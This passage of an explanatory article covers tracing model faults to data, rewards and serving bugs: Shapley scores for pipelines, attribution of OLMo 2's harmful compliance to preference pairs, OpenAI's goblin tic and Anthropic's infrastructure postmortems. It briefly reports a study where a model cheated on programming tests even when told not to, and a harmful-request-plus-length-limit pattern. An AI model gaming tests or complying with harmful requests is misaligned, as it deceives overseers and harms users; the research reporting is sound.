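If $K$ is 1, the prediction depends only on the most similar row. Suppose there are 20 records with one row each, and a row ranks third in similarity to a validation example. That row determines the prediction only if its record is in the subset and the records of the two more similar rows are not. This is true of $2^{17}$ of the $2^{20}$ subsets, or one in eight, and a program can calculate that number without listing the subsets. The Shapley formula weights subsets by size, so the program counts the subsets of each size separately.

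Joins make the counting harder. In the revised paper, *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over Machine Learning Pipelines*, Karlaš, Dao and colleagues (2024) explain that an earlier nearest-neighbour method assumed that each record adds exactly one row and each row depends on exactly one record. Forks violate the first assumption, and joins violate both. To handle joins, they consider two cases for each warehouse. If the warehouse is absent, its orders produce no rows, and if it is present, each row depends only on its order. The program stores these cases in a compact diagram and uses the diagram to count.

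### Similar rankings in much less time

To test the rankings, the researchers took samples of 1,000 training examples and gave about half of them wrong labels, except in two datasets that already contained human errors. They then corrected the labels from the lowest score to the highest and measured accuracy on separate test data. A good ranking should raise accuracy after only a few corrections. In most cases, the nearest-neighbour scores worked about as well as sampling, and sometimes better. Both worked better than correcting labels in random order.

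The table shows the computing time in seconds for one pipeline on census data, with two types of model.

| Method | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 10 rounds | 55 | 48 |
| Sampling, 100 rounds | 611 | 666 |
| Sampling with provenance, 10 rounds | 31 | 3 |
| Sampling with provenance, 100 rounds | 291 | 49 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.5 | 1.5 |

For 100 rounds, provenance alone made sampling about 14 times faster with logistic regression but only twice as fast with XGBoost, probably because XGBoost takes longer to train. Replacing the model saved much more time. On photographs with human labelling errors, it cut the time from six and a half hours for 100 rounds of ordinary sampling to about one second. The 2022 version reports speed-ups of 100 to 1,000 times for logistic regression and up to 10,000 times for XGBoost.

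However, none of the pipelines listed for the experiments in either version contains a join. The census test uses the revised paper's example pipeline with the join removed. The computation is proven to be feasible for cases like the warehouse, but no experiment shows how well the scores find errors in such cases. The errors in the tests were also wrong labels, each belonging to one record, which are easier to trace than a wrong distance shared by many rows.

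Another test comes closer to tracing errors to their origin. The researchers divided the data among 100 simulated providers, with error rates from 0 to 100%, and scored each provider as a whole. Scoring whole providers also makes repair more practical, since a company may find it easier to replace one bad provider than to check thousands of records.

### Errors that the shortcuts can miss

A nearest-neighbour classifier may rank records differently from the real model that it replaces. A mislabelled record far from every validation example is almost never the nearest one, so its score is close to zero. But if the real model is linear, the same record could tilt the model's decision boundary and cause errors elsewhere. Karlaš and colleagues expect the replacement to work well on large datasets, except for models that rely on global properties such as the balance between groups. *On the Inflation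 of KNN-Shapley Value* (2024) found that some harmful records receive positive scores, so an engineer who checks only records with negative scores will miss them.

Computing whole-dataset statistics only once can also hide the source of an error. Suppose a table lists warehouse distances in kilometres, all below 400, except for one entered in metres as 400,000. If the pipeline rescales distances to between 0 and 1, every other warehouse ends up below 0.001, and the model can hardly use distance. Removing the bad record and recomputing the maximum would fix this, but the method keeps the old maximum for every subset, so the record's score does not reflect the damage. Karlaš and colleagues expect such failures to be rare, especially with large training sets. That is reasonable for means, but a single record can set the maximum of a table of any size. They recommend sampling that reruns the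 whole pipeline as a fallback, which would reveal the problem, but an engineer first has to suspect that the fast scores are wrong.

As with connected components, interacting errors are a problem even for exact Shapley values. Suppose a dataset contains two copies of the same wrong record, which lower accuracy by 6 points whether one or both are present, and an unrelated wrong record that lowers it by 2 points. Each copy scores −3, and the unrelated record scores −2. An engineer with time for one correction would choose a copy and gain nothing, because the other copy would still lower accuracy by 6 points. Correcting the unrelated record would gain 2 points.

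More general results support this concern. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) proves that, without assumptions about the utility function, using Shapley values to predict which of two datasets is better can be no more reliable than guessing. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) reports that Shapley values based on validation accuracy sometimes select data no better than chance, and proposes splitting accuracy into simpler utilities. The scores did work in the label tests above, and neither result shows that they usually fail, but relying on them for a new dataset without checking a sample is risky.

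Scores can also go out of date as repairs change the data. When Karlaš and colleagues tried to make a model treat men and women more equally, the best approach recomputed the scores after each batch of corrections. Recomputing them this often is practical only because the nearest-neighbour method is fast.

A Shapley value measures the effect of including a record, but an engineer usually wants to correct the record. Removing warehouse W deletes two training rows, whereas correcting its distance fixes both. The scores also don't show whether the preparation code is at fault, for instance because it joins orders to the wrong warehouses. *Towards Extending XAI for Full Data Science Pipelines* (Geisler and Binnig, 2024) measures the effect of a preparation step by building variants of the pipeline and comparing how much the resulting models rely on each feature.

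### Large models with several training stages

Retraining a language model on every subset of its data would take too much computation, and a nearest-neighbour classifier is not a realistic substitute for a model that writes text. Training-data attribution instead estimates the effect of removing a training example. Influence functions do this with gradients, which indicate how small changes to the model's parameters would affect its error on an example. If similar changes would make the model more likely to produce both a training example and a wrong answer, the example is more likely to have contributed to that answer.

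*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out that one training example's effect is spread thinly over a huge number of parameters, which makes estimates of its influence noisy. It uses gradients of the model's internal states instead. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues adjust a model slightly towards a text it has written and slightly away from it, then measure which training texts the model predicts better or worse. On models with known training data, this method did better than earlier ones on measures of influence.

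Tracing a model's answer back to its training data is harder when the model was trained in several stages. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (2020) notes that earlier methods assumed a single stage and don't carry over easily to a model with pretraining and fine-tuning. Pretraining data affect the final answer only through the parameters from which fine-tuning starts. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) estimates this effect for larger models. To save time, it scores only pretraining texts that resemble the question, so it misses any text that influenced the answer without resembling the question.

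*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) checked attributions by training on selected data. It scored the training texts for GPT-2, a small language model, using the model before and after fine-tuning. Training on texts chosen with either set of scores worked better than training on random texts, and the two sets did about equally well. The paper also compared the scores with the measured effects of training on different subsets. The agreement was only 0.16 for the fine-tuned model, where 1 would be perfect, and slightly higher for the original model. Since the original model had never trained on these texts, the scores may reflect general similarities between texts more than what the final model learned from them.

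This kind of check also measures something different from what an engineer needs to know when investigating an error. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution should be judged by how much it helps with pretraining decisions, but warns that the examples with the most influence in the past may not be the best ones to use next. Conversely, a method that selects useful training data may not find the examples that led to a particular mistake.

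An attribution method for VLMs also has to account for the image. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) links training examples to individual phrases and image regions, and finds that visual evidence can substantially change which examples appear most influential. An engineer who traces a VLM's answer from its text alone could therefore identify the wrong training examples.

### A harmful behaviour traced to preference data

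The most convincing check is to change the suspected data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) did this with OLMo 2, an open language model from the research institute AllenAI. Its developers first trained it on example responses, then on 378,341 preference pairs, each with an accepted and a rejected response to the same prompt.

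After the preference training, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful responses 7.6% of the time when a harmful request ended with an innocent instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Before that stage, it almost never did. The researchers could identify the stage at which the behaviour appeared because the developers had published both versions of the model.

To find the pairs responsible, they ran each pair's accepted and rejected responses through the earlier model and calculated the difference between its average internal states for the two, which approximates the direction in which the pair pushes the model. They calculated a similar direction for the harmful behaviour from 150 prompts and ranked the pairs by how closely their directions matched it. They then removed the top-ranked pairs, or swapped their accepted and rejected responses, and repeated the preference training.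 The table shows the percentage of harmful responses afterwards.

| Ranking method | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Gradients | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Internal states | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Language model rates toxicity | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by internal states, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping those pairs instead reduced harmful responses by 78%, but swapping 30,000 random pairs also reduced them by 35%, so part of the effect of swapping doesn't depend on finding the right pairs. Swapping also lowered accuracy on a set of math problems from 72.5% to about 68%, while removal caused no clear loss.

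The best ranking method depends on how much data the researchers removed. With 3,000 pairs removed, ranking by internal states did worse than ranking by gradients and worse than having a language model rate the responses for toxicity. With gradients, removing 30,000 pairs left more harmful responses than removing 12,000. Some of this could be chance, because the published margins of error cover variation between prompts but not between training runs, and the results for random removal differ by as much as 1.5 points. Still, a fair comparison of the methods required retraining after removals of different sizes.

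Xiao and Aranguri also traced the pairs further back, to the twenty language models that had written the responses. They knew which model had written each response, which is a simple form of provenance, and they removed all data from the four models most overrepresented among the top 3,000 pairs. The share of harmful responses fell to between 1.2% and 3.3%, depending on the ranking method. The best result was an 85% reduction, but they did not compare this with removing four other models, so it is unclear how much the choice of models mattered.

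The error may come from the grading as well as from the source models. In many top-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. GPT-4o had graded the responses, and its scores determined which one was accepted. Better grading might therefore have prevented the behaviour without removing any source model.

The study covers one behaviour in one family of models. According to Xiao and Aranguri, OLMo is the only recent, competitive open model whose developers have released the data and intermediate versions needed for this kind of check. They haven't tested their method on reinforcement learning, where the model learns from responses it writes during training. If the reward is faulty, like the one that spread a verbal habit through several OpenAI models, a stored dataset may contain no wrong record to find.

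## How one training reward spread goblins through several OpenAI models

In November 2025, some ChatGPT users complained that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.1, was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI responded by checking the model's answers for verbal tics, which *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as expressions that recur with little connection to what the text needs. The check included "goblin" and "gremlin" only because a safety researcher had come across a few uses of these words and asked for a count.

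In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI describes how it investigated the habit over the following months and came to suspect one of the rewards that scored the models' answers during reinforcement learning. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which published a few percentages and charts but not the data behind them.

### From a small rise to one personality

In the first count, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI did not find the level alarming, but it doesn't give the starting rate. The word could still have been rare, since a rise from 4 to 11 mentions per 100,000 answers would be a 175% increase. The comparison shows roughly when the use of these words increased, but not why, because a new model differs from the old one in many ways.

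The creatures became conspicuous to staff and users with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. This time, OpenAI broke down ChatGPT's traffic by personality. Users could choose among several personalities, each with its own system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. The "Nerdy" prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Per response, goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it.

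This strong correlation has at least three possible explanations. The prompt may bring out playful words in any model, people who choose Nerdy may talk more about games and fantasy, or training for the personality may have taught the model the habit. OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. That doesn't rule out such a trend, because a prompt that calls for playfulness would also concentrate slang learned from the internet in Nerdy's responses.

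In mid-March, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. This is the closest thing to an experiment in the published account, since the company removed one prompt and presumably left the model unchanged. If the earlier shares still applied, and former Nerdy users saw goblins at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions should have fallen by about two thirds. The drop is good evidence that the prompt triggered many of the mentions, but it doesn't show how the model learned to respond to the prompt this way.

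### Which answers the reward favoured

To find the source in training, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. It compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

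Comparing answers to the same task is a good control, because a fantasy question can't explain why one answer to it scored higher than another. The 76.2% figure is harder to interpret because OpenAI doesn't publish the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores. By chance alone, the reward would favour the creature words in about half of the datasets. The smallest audit that could give 76.2% has 21 datasets, and at least that share would occur by chance about once in 75 such audits. That would be moderate evidence, and weaker if OpenAI compared many reward signals and picked out the most extreme. The traffic had already pointed to Nerdy before the audit, though.

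The comparison also doesn't show that the word itself affected the reward. Answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways. Scoring a counterfactual pair, two answers that are identical except that one says "goblin" and the other "nuisance", would test this, but OpenAI reports no such test. OpenAI also doesn't say who or what gave the scores, though Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) attributes them to human evaluators.

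The reward could spread goblins even if they added nothing to the score. If playful answers score higher and often contain goblins, training makes both more common. The correlation found in the audit is therefore some evidence of a cause, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. How much of the increase came from this reward, and how much from other parts of training, is still unknown.

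The distinction matters more for the repair, because a reward that favors playfulness in general could promote another word after "goblin" is removed. When OpenAI later searched its training data, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, which is consistent with a broader preference for whimsical creatures.

### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

A third of the goblin mentions came from responses without the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI had applied the reward only when that prompt was used. To find out whether the habit was spreading, the company tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

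One possible explanation is that a language model uses the same parameters whatever the prompt. If training adds $\delta$ to the logit (the score) of "goblin" in every context, the word's probability $p$ changes to $p'$ as follows:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{\delta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a rare word, this multiplies the probability by about $e^\delta$ everywhere. With $\delta=1.1$, a probability of 1% under the Nerdy prompt would rise to about 3%, and one of 0.01% without the prompt to about 0.03%. Both roughly triple, but the absolute increase is about a hundred times larger under the prompt. The small increases elsewhere can still add up to many goblins, because the other personalities produced 97.5% of the responses.

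OpenAI concludes that the habit probably transferred from Nerdy training. The parallel rise supports this, but anything else in the same training run that favoured playful language would also have raised both rates. Repeating the run without the Nerdy reward would distinguish between the two explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested such transfer on two small open models in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, partly because of the goblin case. They fine-tuned the models on answers that always contained the word "Goblin", using one system prompt at a time, and counted mentions under other prompts. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". The penalty in the table is an extra term in the training objective that discourages changes to the model's answers when it has no special system prompt.

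| Model and training | Mentions under the training prompt | Average under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B with penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |

Zhao and colleagues trained the habit under a playful mentor prompt, which sounds much like Nerdy, and it mostly stayed there. The mention rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others. This may be consistent with OpenAI's account, because Zhao and colleagues measure an absolute difference, while OpenAI reports a relative one. If the rate rose from 1% to 3% under one prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% under another, the effect would count as narrow by the absolute measure, although both rates had tripled.

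How far a habit spreads may also depend on earlier training. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to answer the same way under the playful prompt as it would without one, then taught it a new behaviour under that prompt. With this earlier training, sycophancy, measured as agreement with wrong solutions, spread much further, and the gap between prompts fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points. For goblins, the gap fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 points.

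These tests used example answers, not a reward, and every example contained the word, so the training signal was much stronger than a slight preference in scoring. The study's reinforcement learning experiment tested a different habit, cheating on programming tests. The model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade it. A habit rewarded under one prompt can therefore spread fully to others, which makes OpenAI's explanation plausible. But nobody outside the company can repeat the test on OpenAI's models with their training history.

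### From one model's answers to the next model's training data

Shared parameters explain how a habit can spread within one model. To explain how it can pass to the next, OpenAI describes a loop:

1. A reward favours playful answers.
2. Some of those answers contain goblins.
3. Training makes such answers more common.
4. Developers use some of the model's answers as examples for fine-tuning.
5. The model that learns from them uses the word more readily.

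At the fourth step, the habit can spread without the reward, because the answers are now ordinary training text and a model that imitates them also learns to use the word. If developers store an answer without its system prompt, the next model is trained on it with no indication that the style belonged to one personality. OpenAI doesn't say whether this happened.

Copying alone needn't make a habit more common, however. Suppose a model uses the word in 1% of its answers, and each new model uses it exactly as often as its fine-tuning data do. The result depends on how developers choose the data:

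| Fine-tuning data | First model | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers from the previous model | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Half such answers, half human texts without the word | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.13% |
| Answers chosen with a score that favours the word | 1% | 1.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% |

In the last row, developers keep 80% of the answers with the word and 50% of the others. This modest preference compounds with each generation. In the second row, the habit continues after the reward ends but slowly fades. Whether the habit persists, fades or grows therefore depends on how developers select and mix the data, and OpenAI hasn't published those details.

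OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". These examples could have fed the loop, but OpenAI doesn't report how many there were, which models wrote them or how many came from Nerdy conversations. It also doesn't report training a model without them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* presents the loop as the established cause of the spread, which goes further than OpenAI's evidence.

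### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Retiring the personality removed a prompt from ChatGPT but left in place the examples the new model was already learning from.

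The increase suggests that more than simple copying was involved. The Nerdy reward may still have been active during part of GPT-5.5's training, developers may have preferred playful answers when they selected the data, or a change unrelated to Nerdy may have been responsible. OpenAI's account doesn't show which of these happened.

When employees noticed the goblins in early tests of GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction telling the model not to mention goblins or similar creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Wired reported the instruction on 28 April 2026, the day before OpenAI published its explanation. The instruction suppresses these mentions without changing what the model has learned, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it. Instructions, like server software, can change a model's answers without changing its weights.

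For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of the data. Doing both makes sense, because the next model could have learned the habit from old answers even without the reward, and the reward could have brought the goblins back even with filtered data. This resembles the first version of the two-component example in the introduction, in which a repair helps only if it fixes both components.

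Because OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data, even a complete disappearance of the goblins wouldn't show whether the reward had mattered, since filtering alone might have been enough. Separating the effects would require training one model with only the reward removed, one with only the data filtered, one with both repairs and one with neither. That is expensive, though Xiao and Aranguri did retrain a much smaller model repeatedly to test their explanation for harmful answers. OpenAI writes that its repairs make goblins less likely to appear too often, but it doesn't report how often a model trained with them mentions goblins.

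### Evidence from outside OpenAI

Before OpenAI published its explanation, Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, posted a chart of creature words in successive GPT models. Arena, whose own traffic contained no instruction against goblins, confirmed that the habit was real. This is independent evidence of the habit, but it doesn't show what caused it.

Other attempts to reproduce it mostly failed. The blog post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports several small tests with ten answers per model and question. When asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 also never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The blogger took these results as evidence against a training reward as the cause.

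The tests were too small for that conclusion. If a model uses the word in one answer out of 200, ten answers will contain no goblins 95% of the time. The tests also asked about favourite words, whereas people had noticed the habit in metaphors during playful conversation or coding work. One reader of the blog post had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour. After the reader praised the first mention of a goblin, more appeared in every other reply. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests the conversation's style matters a great deal.

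OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may be older than GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) cites the blogger's conversations, in which "gremlin" first appeared in November 2024 with GPT-4o and "goblin" in March 2025. The blogger suggests that the words came from Tumblr and Reddit, where people often call themselves goblins or gremlins. In 2024 OpenAI made a deal to train on Reddit's content, and reportedly one for Tumblr's, but there is no public evidence that these data caused the habit.

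The two explanations are compatible. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that a model already produces now and then, so the word must have come from somewhere else first. In *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, andreea also argues that the internet provides the vocabulary. A reward could then have made an occasional word frequent. The early examples therefore weaken the claim that Nerdy training created the habit, but not that it amplified it.

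Evidence about later models is thin. Wu and colleagues' review of verbal tics, which covers sources up to 1 October 2026, found few comparable measurements for the newest releases from any developer. OpenAI's September note on the writing of GPT-6 Sol and Luna gives side-by-side examples of improved wording. These can illustrate the company's aims, but they can't show whether the models have stopped bringing up goblins.

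### A word to count and a label on the traffic

OpenAI could search millions of answers for "goblin" without asking anyone to judge them. It could run the same search on answers from training and on the next model's data, which let it trace the habit through all three. Someone still had to check the context, because word counts also made "frog" look suspicious, but most of its uses turned out to be legitimate.

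The second advantage was that OpenAI had a record of the personality chosen for each ChatGPT response. Without it, OpenAI would have had only an average across all traffic, and 97.5% of those responses didn't use the Nerdy personality. The record also helped OpenAI work out which reward to examine, because Nerdy had its own reward. If the habit had come from a general reward for helpful answers, splitting the traffic by personality might have shown no clear pattern.

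Overfamiliarity, the complaint that prompted the first check, had neither advantage. No single word identifies it, since it can appear in a greeting, a joke or unwanted reassurance, and whether familiarity is excessive depends on the conversation. OpenAI doesn't report whether it found the source.

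## Overlapping faults in the servers and tools that run a model

Users may be right that a model's answers have become worse even if nobody has changed the model. A product also needs servers to do the model's calculations, software to pick each word, and often a harness that supplies instructions and manages the conversation. A fault in any of these can make answers worse without causing a crash.

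Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published accounts of two such episodes, one in 2025 and one in 2026. Each had three separate causes. In 2025 all three were active at the same time for some days, and in 2026 two of the three were. Neither account includes the underlying data.

### Three faults in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes these faults:

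| Fault | Models | Start | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | From 4 September |
| Servers produced corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) |
| Software dropped the most probable token | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September (Haiku), 12 September (Opus 3) |

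The first fault sent some short requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Anthropic doesn't explain why these servers gave worse answers. The second fault, a wrong setting on servers with TPUs (Google's AI chips), occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. As a result, English answers could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The third fault came from a compiler bug.

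Anthropic found these faults one at a time. In a notice quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, it attributed 56.5 hours of poor answers from Opus 4.1 to a software update. The dates match those of the corrupted output, which continued in Sonnet 4 for several more days. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) listed two resolved issues, and three days later the company added Opus 3 to the second issue. Because each discovery explained some of the complaints, Anthropic could easily have stopped looking too early.

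### Complaints that pointed to the wrong date

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which divides requests among servers, unintentionally sent more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Negative reports jumped on 29 August, more than three weeks after the routing fault began. An engineer who looked for a cause around that date would have found the load-balancing change and the deployments of 25 and 26 August, but not the routing fault. Undoing the load-balancing change would have reduced the complaints but left the fault in place. Anthropic admits that it didn't immediately connect the jump even to the load-balancing change.

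A fault that affects a small share of requests can also reach many users. If each request has an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, a third of users who send 50 requests will be misrouted at least once. Anthropic reports that this happened to about 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period. However, follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had a whole conversation of poor answers while others noticed nothing. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Accurate user reports about the same model could therefore contradict each other.

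### A workaround that hid a second bug

At each step, Claude gives every possible next token a probability. The software then picks one at random from the most probable tokens, usually those that together make up 99% or 99.9% of the total. If a setting called temperature is zero, it should always pick the most probable token. The compiler case began when it sometimes didn't:

1. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. They added a workaround.
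2. In August 2025, they traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision. The model calculates probabilities with 16 bits, but XLA, the compiler that translates the code into TPU instructions, can run some operations with 32 bits to save time.
3. On 26 August, they deployed new code that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed.
4. This exposed a bug in another operation, approximate top-k, which quickly finds the most probable tokens. It sometimes returned completely wrong results.

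A precision mismatch can make a token disappear. In a made-up example, two tokens have probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.4005, which both round to about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format. One operation finds the highest probability using 32 bits and gets 0.4005. The next operation keeps only tokens that reach this value, but it reads the rounded numbers, so it discards both.

The workaround had been hiding both the mismatch and the top-k bug, either of which could cause the symptom. Removing the workaround seemed reasonable because the mismatch was real and explained the symptom, but finding one sufficient cause didn't show that it was the only one. To check, the engineers could have removed the workaround in a test and compared the results with those of an exact sort over many batch sizes.

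The approximation should never lose the most probable token. *TPU-KNN* (2022) describes the algorithm, which divides the candidates into bins and keeps the best one from each. The best candidate overall is also the best in its bin, so only lower-ranked candidates can be lost. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, which also suggests that the fault was in the compiled TPU program. Losing the most probable token could have a large effect on an answer. If "Paris" has a probability of 95% and is lost, the software has to choose from tokens that share the remaining 5%.

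The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behaviour also depended on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic doesn't give the exact mechanism, but the way compilers work suggests one. A server processes users' requests in batches, and XLA typically compiles a different program for each batch size. XLA also merges neighbouring operations to save time. A debugging tool that reads out an intermediate result can prevent such a merge, in which case the engineer inspects a different program from the one that failed.

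The size of a batch can depend on how many other people are using the service, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. This makes a faulty component hard to fix, because the engineer can't rely on a rerun to repeat the failure. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there anyway. It also switched to exact top-k, which turned out to slow the system much less than it once had.

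### Comparing a server with a reference

Silent faults are common in software that runs language models. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) found that over 35% of bugs showed symptoms other than a crash. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 resolved silent errors in two popular open-source programs, vLLM and SGLang. The causes were spread fairly evenly over the serving framework (30.6%), the model's implementation (25.5%), low-level calculation code (24.5%) and numerical precision (19.4%), so it is hard to tell from the symptom alone where to look. In one case, benchmark accuracy fell by nearly 30% without a warning, and developers spent months on wrong explanations.

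In about half of the cases, developers compared the program with another one that ran the same model. EKKA automates this. Language-model agents match the components of the two programs and align their intermediate outputs. Let $X_T$ be the output of a component in the suspect program and $X_R$ that of its counterpart in the trusted one, both at low precision, and let $Y_R$ be the trusted output at full precision. The error ratio is

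$$R=\frac{\lVert X_T-Y_R\rVert_2}{\lVert X_R-Y_R\rVert_2+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The denominator measures ordinary rounding error. If that is 2 units, a suspect output that is off by 2.2 units is probably fine, while one that is off by 20 is not. EKKA then looks for the earliest component after which the ratio stays high. It named the right cause on the first attempt for 80% of the errors in its benchmark, at about $30 per case.

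The method would have helped with only some of Anthropic's problems. It checks the model's code and calculations for faults, so it wouldn't find a request sent to the wrong server. It also has to record intermediate results, and Anthropic's compiler bug could change when engineers tried to observe it.

### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks and spot checks, then releases them to a small group before releasing them more widely. It says it relied too much on noisy evaluations.

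*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the noise depends on how the scores are compared. Suppose two versions of a model answer the same 1,000 questions, each with about 50% accuracy. On 60 questions only the old version is right, and on 40 only the new version is right, so accuracy drops by two points. If the two scores are treated as independent, a drop this large would occur by chance about one time in five. A paired test uses only the 100 questions that one version got right and the other got wrong, because the rest don't show which version is better. If quality were unchanged, a split of 60 to 40 or worse would occur about 3% of the time. Kübler and colleagues used this test to detect drops as small as 0.3%.

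Even so, the routing fault would have been hard to find in early August. If a model is normally right half the time and always wrong on misrouted requests, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers its accuracy by 0.4 points. Kübler and colleagues note that optimised models typically disagree with the original on about 10% of questions. At that level of disagreement, a paired test would need about 40,000 questions to detect the drop four times out of five. If 16% of requests were misrouted, fewer than 200 questions would be enough. Both figures assume that test requests are routed in the same way as users' requests. After the episode, Anthropic promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

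Benchmarks can also miss these faults because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a wrong token causes a syntax error, the model may correct the code, and a benchmark that checks only the finished program records a success. The user still sees the strange output and waits longer.

Privacy rules limit engineers' access to users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. When users complained, engineers often couldn't examine the failures they needed to reproduce, so the examples that users shared became important evidence.

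### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had become worse. This time the causes were in the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes:

| Change | Models | Dates | Published effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 4 March–7 April | "Slightly lower intelligence" in internal tests |
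| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 26 March–10 April | No figure |
| Instruction to write less | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 16–20 April | 3% drop on one evaluation, for both Opus models |

The first was a deliberate decision by Anthropic to change the default effort to medium, because high effort sometimes made the model think for so long that the program seemed frozen. Users could change it back, but most didn't.

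The second was a bug in a change meant to save time and money. The harness was supposed to delete old reasoning once, after a session had been inactive for an hour, but it did so again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The deletions also stopped the servers from reusing stored calculations. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner, a complaint that seemed unrelated to those caused by the missing reasoning.

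Two unrelated experiments made this bug harder to reproduce. One concerned message queues and ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, and it suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

The third change limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It passed several weeks of internal tests. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations to measure each line's effect. One of these evaluations showed the 3% drop. The account doesn't specify whether the drop is in percentage points.

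Together, the changes looked like one broad decline because they affected different people at different times, and the combined complaints didn't show when each problem started and ended. Someone who had set the effort to high and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April, while someone who kept the default settings and returned to old sessions would have had one problem from 4 March and two from 26 March.

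### Complaints that the three changes don't explain

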